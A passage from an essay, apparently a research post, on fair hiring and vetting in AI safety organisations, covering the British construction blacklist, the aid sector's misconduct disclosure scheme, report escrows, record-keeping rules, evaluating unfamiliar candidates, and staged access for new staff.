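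Fear of a blacklist can silence critics even if none exists. The person who made the allegation liked to think that Open Philanthropy had no blacklist, but wrote that even a 1 to 20 per cent chance of one made it unwise to question its grants openly. That is reasonable for someone whose salary depends on the funder. If losing their job would be 100 times as bad for them as publishing the criticism would be good, keeping quiet is the better choice whenever they think the risk of losing it by publishing is above 1 per cent.

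Fear of retaliation can also spread without new evidence. One commenter described an information cascade in which a few people say that critics suffer for speaking, others then post anonymously, and their anonymity makes the danger look more real. Another added that people probably overstate this fear because it sounds more respectable than fear of embarrassment. An employer can respond by publishing what records it keeps and who may read them, and by showing people their own entries when they ask. Denying that a blacklist exists wouldn't settle the matter, because an employer that kept one would deny it too.

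### The Consulting Association

A lack of proof can also falsely reassure people, as it did in British construction. In 1999 Parliament gave ministers the power to ban blacklists of trade unionists. Ministers drafted rules in 2003 but shelved them because they lacked hard evidence that anyone was still blacklisting. By then a business called the Consulting Association had been selling construction firms information about workers for around a decade.

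Its manager, Ian Kerr, had worked for the Economic League, an older blacklisting organisation, and Information Rights and Wrongs' *Back to blacklists* (2013) describes his list as inherited from the League. More than 40 firms subscribed, including Balfour Beatty, Costain and Laing O'Rourke. According to SHP's *Secret database held personal information on construction workers*, each firm paid £3,000 a year plus £2.20 for an individual's details, and could add information about "troublesome" workers to warn the others.

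The firms paid Kerr £478,937 between April 2006 and February 2009, according to Building's *Information Commissioner to serve Enforcement Notices*. If 40 firms each paid three annual fees, those fees came to £360,000. The rest would have bought about 54,000 checks, so the firms were evidently using the list for routine hiring.

The files covered workers' jobs, personal relationships, union activity and politics. Hunton's *ICO Dawn Raid Uncovers Covert Database of Construction Workers* quotes notes such as "ex-shop steward, definite problems" and "Irish ex-Army, bad egg", neither of which describes anything the person did wrong. Hemmings writes in *Every man a capitalist* that entries were often little more than gossip, and that firms also turned people away for raising health and safety concerns.

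Errors persisted because the workers didn't know they had files. A firm that read "bad egg" turned the man away, so it never saw the work that might have proved the note wrong. The firm that had supplied the note had no reason to revisit it. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, explains in its *Construction blacklist letter and factsheet* that much of the information was too old and incomplete for it to identify the person concerned. A contractor checking a common name could easily have had the same trouble and rejected the wrong worker.

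Many people in the industry knew about the operation. An executive quoted by the campaign magazine Hazards called it "an open secret" and described annual meetings of the firms' personnel directors. The workers could do little without documents.

The regulator raided Kerr's office in early 2009 and seized a database of 3,213 names. Hemmings writes that this was a small fraction of the material, and that the rest was destroyed after investigators left it behind. Personnel Today's *Blacklisting ban call after construction sector data protection scandal* reports that Kerr had never notified the regulator that he was handling personal data. A court fined him £5,000 for this kind of breach, about 1 per cent of what the firms had paid him in three years.

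Some files were still circulating after the seizure. The following year, Hankinson reported in the trade magazine Building that a worker had received his own file at home, posted anonymously. The worker knew of at least eight files in circulation and feared that they could stop him working again. A decision by the Information Rights Tribunal records that 2,068 people had asked the regulator for their data and 172 had received copies. Most of the others may never have been on the list, but some may have had files that nobody could match to them.

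Workers sued the firms for conspiracy and defamation. In 2016, seven years after the raid, eight of the largest firms apologised in the High Court as part of a settlement. The Canary reports that compensation totalled £80 million but that about 30 of the subscribing companies never faced litigation.

The scandal finally persuaded ministers to use their power. Since March 2010, the Employment Relations Act 1999 (Blacklists) Regulations have forbidden anyone in Great Britain to compile, use, sell or supply a list of people who have belonged to a union or taken part in its activities, if the list is meant to help employers discriminate against them. Someone who loses a job because of such a list can go to an employment tribunal, which normally awards at least £5,000 if they win. The Employment Rights Act 2025 allows ministers to extend the ban, through new regulations, to lists made for another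 purpose but later used to discriminate.

The ban in the regulations concerns trade unions, so it probably would not apply if several AI safety organisations shared a list of researchers they considered indiscreet or "not truth-seeking". Researchers on the list would have to rely on data protection and defamation law or, in California, on the rules against using misrepresentation to keep a former employee from getting work.

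### Asking former employers about proven misconduct

Humanitarian staff who had sexually abused people could leave one charity and join another. After allegations about Oxfam staff in Haiti became public in 2018, the UK's aid minister suggested a global register of aid workers. Devex's *Oxfam sexual abuse scandal* reports the objection that organisations could face defamation suits if they kept a list of people who had been accused but not convicted.

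A group of aid organisations instead agreed on questions that employers would ask one another. Under the Misconduct Disclosure Scheme (2018), which took effect in January 2019, a recruiting organisation asks a candidate's employers from at least the last five years whether they found that the candidate had committed sexual exploitation, sexual abuse or sexual harassment. An employer that did so gives the type of misconduct, the disciplinary measure and the date. Employers can also disclose ongoing investigations.

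Only authorised staff send the answers, and the recruiter must tell the candidate about the request. The scheme recommends asking just before an offer, so that employers exchange as little of this information as possible. The former employer is encouraged to tell the candidate what it sends, and must let them see it or comment where the law or its own policy requires. It must send an update if an investigation later ends in a finding of misconduct. It can leave out a finding of harassment if the risk is too small to justify the damage to the candidate, unless it dismissed the person for the harassment.

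| | Consulting Association | Misconduct Disclosure Scheme |
|---|---|---|
| **Where the information is** | One secret database | Each employer's own records |
| **What it covers** | Union activity, politics, relationships, gossip | Findings of sexual misconduct |
| **Who supplies it** | Any subscribing firm | The employer that made the finding |
| **What the candidate knows** | Nothing | That the recruiter is asking |
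| **Age of the information** | No evident limit | Usually the last five years |

The scheme publishes yearly totals, which for 2019 to 2023 come from the Misconduct Disclosure Scheme's *Implementation Data*.

| Year | Requests | Responses | Candidates rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,681 | 1,850 | 36 |
| 2020 | 7,795 | 5,817 | 39 |
| 2021 | 18,995 | 16,952 | 71 |
| 2022 | 57,065 | 51,247 | 88 |
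| 2023 | 50,667 | 43,651 | 151 |

Later figures are running totals. IASC's *IA PSEA Coordinators Community of Practice Meeting* (2025), minutes from a forum of humanitarian agencies, reports 580 rejections over the scheme's first six years. The UK foreign ministry, FCDO (2026), reports more than 220,000 checks and 677 rejections by the end of 2025. Subtraction gives about 195 rejections in 2024 and 97 in 2025, with roughly 83,000 checks over the two years. CHS Alliance, a network of aid organisations, reports a slightly different total of 667 rejections. It isn't clear why rejections halved in 2025, but aid agencies were losing staff to funding cuts that year and may have hired fewer people.

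The scheme's checks have led to the rejection of 677 people, about 1 for every 325 checks, but not all of them had committed misconduct. The scheme counts rejections based on "negative or absent" information, so some candidates may have lost a job because a former employer couldn't or wouldn't answer. In 2023, about 14 per cent of requests got no response. The scheme recorded no upheld complaints or lawsuits about its use between 2019 and 2023.

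*The UK’s approach to safeguarding in the humanitarian sector*, a review by the UK's aid watchdog, ICAI, covering 2017 to 2021, quotes a description of the scheme as a "narrow solution to a narrow problem". At that time, organisations used the scheme mainly for international recruits, although most of the workforce was hired locally. Someone could also resign before an investigation finished, leaving the employer with no finding to report. ICAI saw no evidence yet that the UK's wider efforts against sexual exploitation and abuse had made them less common.

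The checks are also only as reliable as the investigations behind them. On members with little capacity to investigate, the Misconduct Disclosure Scheme's *Frequently Asked Questions* says there is very limited evidence of stunted careers and plenty of evidence of abusers finding new jobs. The recruiter can judge how far to trust the former employer. That may well be true, but someone wrongly found guilty by a bad investigation would have to explain the finding to every participating employer for five years. The same page says that a candidate who refuses consent to the checks will very often be ruled out.

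Some members of the Misconduct Disclosure Scheme haven't followed it fully. A panel overseeing the scheme recommended publishing only combined figures for 2020, to avoid criticism of members that had partly adopted it. *Oxfam investigated over vetting failures, eight years after Haiti scandal* (O'Neill, 2026) reports an insider's claim that nearly half of Oxfam's new staff between 2022 and 2024 lacked complete disclosure checks.

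An AI safety organisation could join the scheme now, since it is open to every kind of organisation, charges no fee and has members with fewer than ten employees. The scheme's questions cover only sexual misconduct, but employers could ask similar questions about other conduct. A recruiter might ask, "Did you investigate and find that this person shared confidential material without permission?" To answer that honestly, the former employer needs to have investigated properly, which is hard in a team of eight, where nearly everyone may be a friend or rival of the accused. Several small organisations could share the cost of an outside investigator when one of them needs one.

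### Information escrow

The disclosure scheme can't help with misconduct that nobody reports. Many people hesitate to be the first to accuse someone but would come forward if they knew they weren't alone. An information escrow lets them record an accusation privately, and a neutral keeper releases it only if a second person names the same individual. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic described the general idea in 2012.

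Callisto, an American non-profit, built an escrow for reports from students who had been sexually assaulted and began running it on university campuses in 2015. A student could write a dated account, then keep it private, send it to the university, or ask for its release if someone else named the same attacker. In a later version, a match goes to a legal counsellor, who contacts each person separately to explain their options. The system encrypts the entries so Callisto's staff can't read them.

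Callisto reported that survivors who visited its campus site were several times as likely to report an assault to their university as those who did not, and that they reported months sooner. About 15 per cent of those who asked for matching got a match. The figures are encouraging, but people who visit a reporting site are probably more willing than others to report. The figures also don't measure how often an accusation was mistaken, and Callisto didn't design the system for hiring decisions.

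A small field would have few people to make the second report. If someone has mistreated n people, and each independently enters a report with probability q, the chance of at least two reports is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ − nq(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹

| People mistreated | Chance of a match if 25% report | Chance of a match if 50% report |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 25% |
| 4 | 26% | 69% |
| 8 | 63% | 96% |

An escrow would therefore mostly catch people who have harmed many others, unless victims trust it enough to use it. It could do nothing about a single serious incident, so whoever runs it has to tell people they can report without waiting for a match.

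Matches would also be more common for prominent people. If 1 in 100 of a person's colleagues would enter an unfair or trivial complaint, someone who has worked with 20 people has about a 2 per cent chance of getting at least two. For a director who has dealt with 200, the chance is about 60 per cent. Two people could also agree to make a false report, or report the same rumor without knowing that they share a source.

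For these reasons, a match should lead to an inquiry and never directly to a rejection. The escrow should accept only first-hand accounts of defined conduct, such as threats or unpaid wages. No employer or funder should run it, because many of the people who might use it depend on those organisations for work.

### Rules for a record

The rules below would prevent most of what went wrong at the Consulting Association. None of them requires much money.

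| Rule | What it means in practice |
|---|---|
| **Defined conduct** | The entry describes an act, from a list of serious acts the employer has published |
| **Standard of proof** | The entry states how sure the employer had to be and what evidence it had |
| **Notice** | The person learns of the entry before anyone relies on it |
| **Correction** | The person can add a reply and get errors fixed |
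| **Expiry** | The employer deletes the entry on a set date unless somebody gives a new reason to keep it |
| **Named decision-maker** | One person signs the entry and answers for it |
| **Appeal** | Someone who took no part in the decision can overturn it |

A commenter on the blacklist allegation makes a good case for the first rule. They think phrases like "weak epistemics" and "not truth-seeking" are often empty, and would rather hear that a person "seems to make hyperbolic and false claims a lot". That description is still an opinion, but the person it describes can ask which claims it refers to.

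An employer could use the ordinary standard of proof in civil courts, that an allegation is more likely than not to be true. With the invented rates for warnings used earlier, two independent accounts give only a 34 per cent chance that it is true, so the employer would also need a third account, a document or an admission. The employer may still limit someone's access on weaker evidence, but it shouldn't record the allegation as fact.

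The intern whose colleagues accused a finalist of bullying provides a useful test. A careless manager might write this:

> Bullied an intern at the last lab, everyone knows. Weak epistemics too. Don't interview. Let the others know.

This note breaks every rule in the table. "Bullied" could cover anything from one harsh remark to a year of abuse, and "everyone" turned out to be one officemate. The second sentence is unrelated to the first but makes it look more serious. Nobody signed or dated the note, so a manager who finds it in 2031 won't know whom to ask. The last sentence spreads these faults to other employers, who may later repeat the story back as if they had confirmed it.

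After a proper inquiry, the manager could write this instead:

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Conduct** | Told an intern in two group meetings in spring 2025 that their work was worthless |
| **Evidence** | Separate accounts from two people who were present; the candidate confirmed the remarks |
| **Standard** | More likely than not |
| **Candidate's reply** | Apologised to the intern that May; had never had any training in supervising people |
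| **Effect** | Not suitable now for a post supervising three interns; no bar to posts without staff |
| **Decision** | Head of operations, 4 December 2026; appeal to a trustee outside the hiring team |
| **Delete** | 4 December 2027 |
| **Sharing** | None |

The candidate may still think the decision is harsh, but they can see what it was about and which jobs remain open to them. They can also point out mistakes, such as that one of the two witnesses wasn't at the second meeting.

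The manager shouldn't share the entry with other employers, because the manager never employed the candidate and is relying on what people from another lab said. An organisation that wants to know about the candidate's conduct at that lab should ask the lab. Each finding then has one source, which can correct it, and managers don't copy one another's notes.

The deletion date is a compromise between keeping evidence and discarding outdated information. Federal rules require most American employers with at least 15 staff to keep application records for a year, partly so that a rejected candidate can bring a discrimination claim. After that, a note about harsh remarks is of little use, because the candidate may have changed. A finding of violence could justify keeping the record longer, with a review each year.

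Appeals are hardest in very small organisations, where everyone may have taken part in the decision. A trustee can hear the appeal, or two organisations can agree to hear each other's appeals. The person hearing the appeal should read the evidence before reading the original decision.

These rules conflict with the confidentiality that managers sometimes promise to sources. If a source won't let the candidate learn even the type of concern, the employer can't give proper notice. The employer can keep the account in a restricted file in case someone else reports the same thing, but shouldn't treat it as a standing reason for rejection. Threats to people's safety are the main exception.

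Strict rules will lead some managers to keep everything in their heads, and a remembered grudge is harder to challenge than a written one. But it also spreads less easily, and it leaves when the manager does. An organisation can discourage the habit by requiring a written reason for rejecting any finalist, so that a manager who relies on a private warning must either record it or lie.

### Rights over the records

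In the European Union and the UK, people can ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. The organisation normally has to answer within a month and say where the data came from, if it knows. People can also have inaccurate data corrected and sometimes deleted, and can object to its use. These rights cover opinions as well as facts, so they would apply to a note calling someone a "bad egg".

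The organisation can remove details that would identify a source if disclosing them would be unreasonable. The UK's exemption for confidential references probably doesn't cover the manager's own note about whether to interview the person again. Stricter rules apply to information about union membership, political opinions, health, sex life and alleged crimes. A European employer should get legal advice before keeping any list of people accused of assault.

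American rights are patchier. California's privacy law lets job applicants see, correct and delete much of what a large company holds about them, but it generally doesn't cover non-profits, which employ many people in AI safety. Another California law lets current and former employees inspect their personnel files, but the exceptions include letters of reference.

Under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, a group that regularly collects information about people and supplies it to employers can count as a consumer reporting agency, even if it is a non-profit cooperative that charges nothing. It would then have to follow reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy, investigate disputes (usually within 30 days), and leave out most adverse information older than seven years, though that limit doesn't apply to jobs paying $75,000 or more. These rules generally don't cover an employer that only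 describes its own experience with a former worker, but they might cover a few friends who set up a shared spreadsheet of people to avoid.

A candidate in Europe who suspects that a note exists could write:

> Please send me the personal data you hold about me, including interview notes, staff messages about my application, and any record of whether I may apply again. Please also tell me where you got it, whom you've shared it with and when you'll delete it.

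An employer that has followed the rules above can answer this request in an afternoon, and the candidate will already have seen most of the contents. The request won't reveal opinions that people have shared only in conversation.

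## Assessing candidates nobody can vouch for

A candidate with a spotless record can still be at a disadvantage because nobody the manager trusts has met them. Such candidates nearly always have referees, but the manager doesn't know those referees and so can't tell whether they are strict or generous.

### Who lacks a trusted referee

Career changers are probably the largest group. A hospital administrator may have three former supervisors who could describe years of careful work with patient records but have never met anyone in AI safety. *AI safety is maturing*, an EA Forum analysis, draws on seven interviews and one written reply from senior staff at organisations in the field. It suggests that managers who have spent most of their careers in AI safety or effective altruism find backgrounds in consulting, government or industry hard to interpret.

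Other candidates have nobody to vouch for them because they live far from the field's centres. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a field concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where some researchers live with, date and socialise online with one another. Someone doing similar work in Nairobi will rarely meet them. Policy jobs have their own centres, mainly Washington and Brussels.

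Foreign applicants often have referees who write in a second language and follow different customs, so a sentence that sounds lukewarm in California may be high praise where the referee works. Some jobs are closed to these applicants regardless of their references. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published work on hiring in the field, notes that some posts in public institutions require citizenship or a security clearance.

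Former intelligence staff, and increasingly people from AI companies, have done secret work, so the colleagues who know them well can't say much. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff reviewed papers before publication, which made researchers wonder whether some projects were worth starting. Someone could do three years of excellent work there and have nothing they can show an employer. Politely refusing to describe that work in an interview is mild evidence of discretion.

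Candidates in the last group have had only one manager, who mistreated them. That manager is the obvious referee but has a motive to disparage them. These candidates can offer a colleague, a client or an old written appraisal instead, and the hiring manager should accept these without insisting on a full account of what happened.

### What silence means

If a manager asks five friends about a finalist and none of them has heard of the person, the manager may feel uneasy. But the friends would have given the same answer whether or not the candidate was trustworthy, so it doesn't change the odds that the candidate is untrustworthy. A lack of complaints is informative only when it comes from people who would have noticed a problem, such as ten of the candidate's former colleagues.

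A manager who has never heard of a candidate has reason to doubt them only if the manager would probably have heard of a good candidate with that background. This doubt is reasonable when someone claims to have spent four years at a laboratory where the manager knows twenty people, and the manager should then check that the candidate worked there. It isn't reasonable when the candidate comes from a hospital in Leeds, because the manager wouldn't have heard of them however good they were.

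Hiring an unknown candidate is also less risky than it seems. At the invented rates used earlier, hiring people with no reference instead of people with a clean one would lead to about one extra betrayal in every 770 hires. It would also lead to about one extra case of mistreating colleagues in every 40 hires. That higher rate is a good reason to find somebody who has worked with the candidate, but the manager doesn't have to know that person.

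### How many strong candidates the rule discards

Suppose 200 people apply for a post and someone the manager trusts knows 40 of them. If 10 per cent of those 40 and 10 per cent of the other 160 are strong candidates, there are 4 strong candidates in the first group and 16 in the second. A manager who considers only those 40 discards 16 of the 20 strong candidates before reading any applications.

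The people with contacts may be better on average, since some of them made those contacts by doing good work. If they are twice as likely as the others to be strong, the 40 include 8 strong candidates, and the rule still excludes 16 of the 24 strong candidates overall.

| Share of known applicants who are strong | Strong and known | Strong and unknown | Strong candidates lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 16 | 80% |
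| 20% | 8 | 16 | 67% |
| 40% | 16 | 16 | 50% |

Known applicants would have to be four times as likely to be strong before the rule kept even half of the strong candidates.

A manager with one vacancy may not mind, since four strong candidates are enough to fill it. But the best candidate is probably not among those four. If all 20 strong candidates are equally likely to be the best, the manager's chance of seeing the best one is 1 in 5, or 1 in 3 in the version with 24. The four may also turn the job down, particularly if every other employer in the field is recruiting from the same 40 people.

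The rule does save effort. Alex Altair, who had recently chosen people for a new research team called Dovetail, told Transformer that it is "just so much easier" to deal with someone familiar, while a stranger from the internet has to be vetted. Reading the other 160 applications at five minutes each would take about 13 hours. That is a lot of time for a small team, but little compared with the years the new hire may stay.

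A work test would identify strong candidates much better than acquaintance does. Suppose a test passes 80 per cent of strong candidates and 10 per cent of the rest. Of the 160 unknown applicants, about 13 strong ones and 14 others would pass, so nearly half of those who pass would be strong. An untested applicant with a trusted contact would have a 20 per cent chance of being strong, even on the generous assumption that having a contact doubles the chance. Employers that can't test everyone could test the people they know and a random sample of the plausible applicants they don't, then compare the two groups.

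### What applicants and hiring managers report

Many strangers never reach a test because they don't hear about the job. gergo (2025), in *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles (FBB #5)*, guessed that as many as 30 to 50 per cent of paid roles in the movement don't go through a traditional open hiring round. Conor Barnes, commenting on the post, estimated that employers make more than 80 per cent of senior hires without a public advertisement, but only about 20 per cent of junior ones. Both figures are impressions, but they fit what the organisations themselves said in *AI safety is maturing*, where four contributors said outright that personal connections were the most common way to hire and nearly all the others implied it.

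The leader of one organisation in that analysis said hiring was not among their main problems, because a referral had just filled their latest vacancy. Nothing appears wrong from inside such an organisation, because the people who would have applied don't show up in its records.

Those who do apply can find rejections hard to interpret. The applicant who wrote *Not knowing how this ends* applied to jobs, programmes, conferences and incubators, and was repeatedly rejected with little explanation. The applicant couldn't tell whether the cause was a lack of expertise, poor networking, or being "insufficiently legible" to the people deciding. Each would call for quite a different remedy, so one sentence of honest feedback from an employer could save such a person months.

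gergo thinks the missing ingredient is often context, meaning familiarity with the field's ideas, organisations and habits of speech. The post lists dozens of things an applicant might be expected to know, from "scout mindset" to the names of prominent opponents of AI safety. It describes a skilled professional whom Open Philanthropy rejected in the first round for a chief of staff job. After attending an effective altruism conference, the professional said, "Oh, I get it now."

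Some jobs, such as advising donors on AI safety, do require knowledge of the field, including which projects have already failed. But a manager can easily mistake a lack of vocabulary for a lack of commitment, and *AI safety is maturing* warns that most hiring practices don't separate the two. Someone can care a great deal about AI risk without having heard the phrase "takeoff speed", and someone less committed can learn the vocabulary from podcasts.

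David Kristoffersson, a hiring manager at a small AI safety and governance group, wrote in a reply to gergo that the field hires too many insiders. Kristoffersson thinks it doesn't matter much whether applicants know the field's jargon, people or events, but it matters a lot that they want to have an impact, take the risks and fairly short timelines seriously, and have thought about them. Kristoffersson wrote that they also need to understand the ideas or be able to pick them up.

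This is a much fairer test than asking who knows the applicant, because a stranger can pass it by reading and thinking. It still excludes some people who could do the job. An accountant who expects powerful AI to take thirty years might keep the books, and the organisation's secrets, perfectly well. Agreement on aims is evidence about motivation and about how often the team will argue over strategy. It is weak evidence of honesty, and an employer that treats it as a security check will trust articulate believers too easily.

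gergo expects context to count for less in information security, operations and some empirical research. Security and operations staff often have the widest access of anyone in an organisation, so these are roles where employers will be most tempted to insist on a trusted contact. They are also roles where outsiders from banks, hospitals and government have the most relevant experience.

Managers disagree about how quickly an outsider can catch up. *AI safety is maturing* reports that one organisation hired a senior professional with no AI safety experience to work with outside institutions, and that the new hire learned enough in weeks and made the organisation much more efficient. A commenter who used to run a regional AI safety group doubted that this would normally work without a lot of individual mentoring, and pointed out that an employee who never understands the strategy is hard to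 promote. Both may be right, since one successful hire is weak evidence of how such hires usually turn out.

Age and politics may also play a part. Geoffrey Miller, another commenter on gergo's post, had often met younger people in effective altruism who assumed that older people were closed-minded, and he thought applicants also had to signal left-leaning views. Patrick Gruban, who had just turned 50, hadn't experienced such prejudice and found people receptive. But gergo says managers filling senior jobs may prefer someone with less experience over the risk of arguing with an older professional about which AI risks matter most. That preference reduces conflict, but it excludes the people most likely to notice when an inexperienced team is making a familiar mistake.

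*AI safety is maturing* concedes that the difficulty of getting in might serve as a filter, because only determined people persist. But it also selects for people with savings and free time. In *Experience of a generalist transitioning into AI safety* (2026), a freelance web designer describes treating paid work like a side project for six months. In that time the designer did two substantial volunteer projects for AI safety organisations, took courses and attended events, and had promising leads but no confirmed contract. The designer had also heard rumours of exploitation, which is easy to imagine when people believe the cause is urgent and have to work for free before anyone will pay them.

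### Experiments that gave strangers a track record

Economists have tested what happens when an employer or researcher supplies the missing evidence. Pallais (2014), in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, observes that hiring an inexperienced worker reveals how good they are. If that information is public, the worker and later employers benefit from it, but the first employer pays for it. Employers therefore hire too few inexperienced workers, unless the workers can compensate them for the risk.

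Pallais hired 952 randomly selected workers in an online marketplace, then publicly posted detailed evaluations of some and coarse evaluations of the others. Being hired substantially improved workers' later employment, and so did getting a detailed evaluation. Because the workers were hired at random, the improvement can't have come from Pallais picking better people.

Ahmed, Tirmazee and Wu (2025) report in *Beliefs, Reputation, and Barriers to Entry in Online Labor Markets* that few novice freelancers charge less to make up for having no reputation. The novices they surveyed believed that employers take a low price as a sign of poor quality, and many were unsure of their own ability. Applicants who offer to work unpaid for an AI safety organisation may have the same worry, and the organisation would do better to pay them.

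Abel, Burger and Piraino (2020), in *The Value of Reference Letters*, studied a cheaper way to supply evidence. They designed a standard form for former employers to rate a worker's skills, and encouraged 441 young South African job seekers to get one completed. About 31 per cent returned it. The researchers then sent 2,050 applications to real vacancies, such as cleaning, retail and call-centre jobs, attaching the completed form to only some of each person's applications.

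The letter raised the share of applications that got any reply from 4.2 to 6.7 per cent, and the share that got an interview request from 2.4 to 3.9 per cent. Women accounted for the gain, as their chance of a reply roughly doubled while men's barely changed.

The letters also helped employers choose better. The job seekers had taken a reading and arithmetic test whose results the employers never saw. Without a letter, someone who scored one standard deviation higher on the test was only 0.6 percentage points more likely to get a reply. With a letter, the difference was 2.6 points. The employers didn't know the referees and couldn't tell how strict they were, but the ratings still led them towards more able applicants.

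Employers replied more often to people with better ratings, except when a letter gave top marks in every category, as about 11 per cent did. Those letters didn't help the people who sent them, presumably because employers didn't believe them. Employers were wrong to discount these letters, because the people who had them had done best on the test. A hiring manager who gets a glowing reference from a stranger should ask for examples before dismissing it.

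In a second experiment, Abel and colleagues encouraged about half of 1,267 other job seekers to obtain a letter and use it however they liked. Three months later, about 12 per cent of the women in the comparison group had work, and the rate was 5.9 percentage points higher among encouraged women. Encouraged men did no better than the comparison group. Women were more likely to attach the letter to an application, which explains part of the difference between women and men.

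When the research began, only about 4 per cent of job seekers with work experience had a reference letter, and 86 per cent said they had never asked for one. Among those who tried after being encouraged, 4 per cent said the employer refused. A text message about the benefits of letters raised the share who obtained one by about 13 percentage points, while offering money had no clear effect. Career changers may be making the same mistake if they assume that a former supervisor in another field couldn't help them.

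Helping some applicants with reference letters may just move jobs to them from other people. Abel and colleagues found no sign that applicants without a letter did worse when they competed against people who had one, but their study was too small to detect such an effect reliably. They also point out that where employers' ratings are common, people who have never had a job do worse because nobody can rate them. An AI safety employer that starts relying on outside referees should therefore keep another way in for people applying for their first job.

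These experiments involved low-paid work, and neither measured theft or indiscretion. But they show that evidence from a stranger can improve an employer's choices. The costs are easier to justify when someone other than the first employer pays, so funders have a good reason to support fellowships and paid trials.

### What can replace a trusted contact

No substitute covers everything a good colleague might know, so an employer needs a combination that suits the job.

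| Method | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Referees from other fields** | How the candidate handled secrets, mistakes and junior staff | How strict the referee is; skills the old job didn't need |
| **Work test** | Whether the candidate can do the task | How they treat people; what they do when nobody is assessing them |
| **Paid trial** | How they take correction and work with the team | Conduct over months; anything they hide for a few days |
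| **Supervised fellowship** | Several months of work, seen by a mentor in the field | People who can't get a place or can't afford to take one |
| **Formal vetting** | False identities, convictions, some foreign and financial ties | Carelessness, bullying, plans nobody has recorded |

A referee from another field can answer the same questions as any other referee. A manager might ask a hospital supervisor, "Can you remember a time when it would have been easy to share private material?" The supervisor might recall that a journalist phoned about a famous patient and the candidate refused to confirm that the patient was there. That is better evidence of discretion than a friend's remark that the candidate seems solid. To judge how generous the supervisor's assessment is, the manager can ask how many people the supervisor has managed in similar jobs and how many were better than the candidate.

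Kaplan-Moss skips references for people seeking their first job, reasoning that a teacher or family friend knows nothing relevant. This makes sense for an ordinary software job, but if the job involves confidential material, it may still be worth asking whether the candidate has ever been responsible for something private, perhaps as a helpline volunteer or treasurer of a student society. If they haven't, the employer can start them on public work.

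*AI safety is maturing* reports that work tests are already the main evidence in operations hiring, but questions whether they always measure what the job requires. Candidates can also have an AI system complete a take-home test, so the team can follow the test with a half-hour session in which the candidate explains their choices and changes the work to meet a new requirement. Kaplan-Moss warns that a competent person who is unpleasant to work with can pass a work test, and that a smooth talker can get through an interview. A strong test result therefore shouldn't replace a call to someone who used to report to the candidate.

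Trials show more of how a person behaves with colleagues. gergo mentions one organisation that flew its two leading candidates to its office to work beside the team for a week. Few people with a demanding job or small children can accept such an invitation on short notice, and a foreign candidate may need a visa. Spreading a paid trial over several evenings, or doing it remotely, would let more of them take part. Another commenter on the post suggests hiring established professionals for a single project, such as a lobbying campaign. They can stay if it goes well, or both sides can part without anyone having been rejected.

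Fellowships are the most thorough substitute because a mentor watches the fellow for months and can then serve as a referee employers know. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete technical research fellowships in 2026. MATS, one of the best-known programmes, reports that 80 per cent of its pre-2025 alumni went on to work in AI safety. But many fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, and most look for research skills. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* therefore concludes that personal connections remain the most promising route for people in operations and similar work. It suggests that programmes could send applicants they narrowly reject straight to another programme's interview stage, which would give a second chance to those rejected by a tired reader.

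One advantage of formal vetting for strangers is that it relies more on records than on friends. A candidate from a village in Ghana can prove their identity and employment as well as someone from Berkeley, although the records may take longer to arrive. The employer should allow for that delay when setting deadlines and shouldn't count slow paperwork against anyone.

### Staged access over a first year

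Staged access exists because an employer will know more about a new hire after working with them, however good the substitutes for vouching are. The practice has some precedent. Transformer reports that access to models already varies within AI companies, and that some employees say they have little more access than academics do.

Suppose the team of twelve that tests AI models hires a hospital database engineer whom nobody in the field knows. The job will eventually involve testing for dangerous cyber abilities. Before the engineer accepts, the manager shows them this plan.

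| When | What the engineer can open | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| **Weeks 1–4** | Public models, open code, made-up data | Identity and right-to-work checks; calls to two hospital referees |
| **Months 2–3** | One partner's unpublished results, read-only | Security training; a discussion of three practice cases, such as a file sent to the wrong address |
| **Months 4–6** | An unreleased model, through a logged interface | Two colleagues review the access logs; the engineer completes a formal review of foreign contacts and financial ties |
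| **Months 7–12** | Hazardous tests, with a colleague present | The supervisor writes down examples of how the engineer handled confidential material and mistakes |
| **From month 13** | Hazardous tests alone, still logged | The manager and somebody outside the team review the year |

At no stage can the engineer, or anyone else, move model weights alone.

Each stage should open on its planned date unless the manager gives a specific written reason for the delay. Otherwise a busy manager will forget the review, or keep postponing it over a vague feeling, and the engineer will spend a second year on made-up data. The engineer should see the reason and be able to ask someone else to reconsider the delay. The manager should also say beforehand what happens if a stage never opens, such as a move to other work or a period of paid notice.

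A mistake that the engineer reports promptly shouldn't delay anything, but hiding one is a good reason to stop and talk. If admitting to a misdirected email adds three months of waiting, the next person who misdirects one will keep quiet, and the team will lose its best source of information about its own weaknesses.

An example with invented figures shows what the year can reveal. Suppose 20 per cent of new hires are careless. Each month, a careless person has a 20 per cent chance of a lapse that colleagues notice, and a careful person has a 3 per cent chance, regardless of what happened in other months.

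| Months without a noticeable lapse | Chance that the hire is careless |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 3 | 12% |
| 6 | 7% |
| 12 | 2% |

Three clean months multiply the odds of carelessness by about 0.56, whereas a clean reference, at the rates assumed earlier, multiplies the odds of a problem by 0.74. So by the end of the first spring, the team would have better evidence than a clean reference could have given it. This works only if the engineer has handled sensitive information. Someone who works only with public data for a year will look discreet whatever they are like, so the plan gives the engineer a partner's results in the second month.

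### Cost, suspicion and the patient insider

Staged access is a burden on a small team. A senior colleague who supervises the engineer for two hours a week spends about 52 hours on it over six months, and somebody also has to set up the permissions and read the logs. Meanwhile, the engineer can't do the whole job at first. Waiting twelve months for a fully effective colleague is a serious loss for anyone who expects powerful AI within a few years.

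Teams can save time by planning the work around the stages, so that the engineer starts with the infrastructure that has to run on public models anyway. Most jobs need far fewer stages. An events manager needs none, and a policy researcher might get a partner's drafts after a month. A team that can't spare time for any supervision should ask whether it is ready to bring in someone new for hazardous work.

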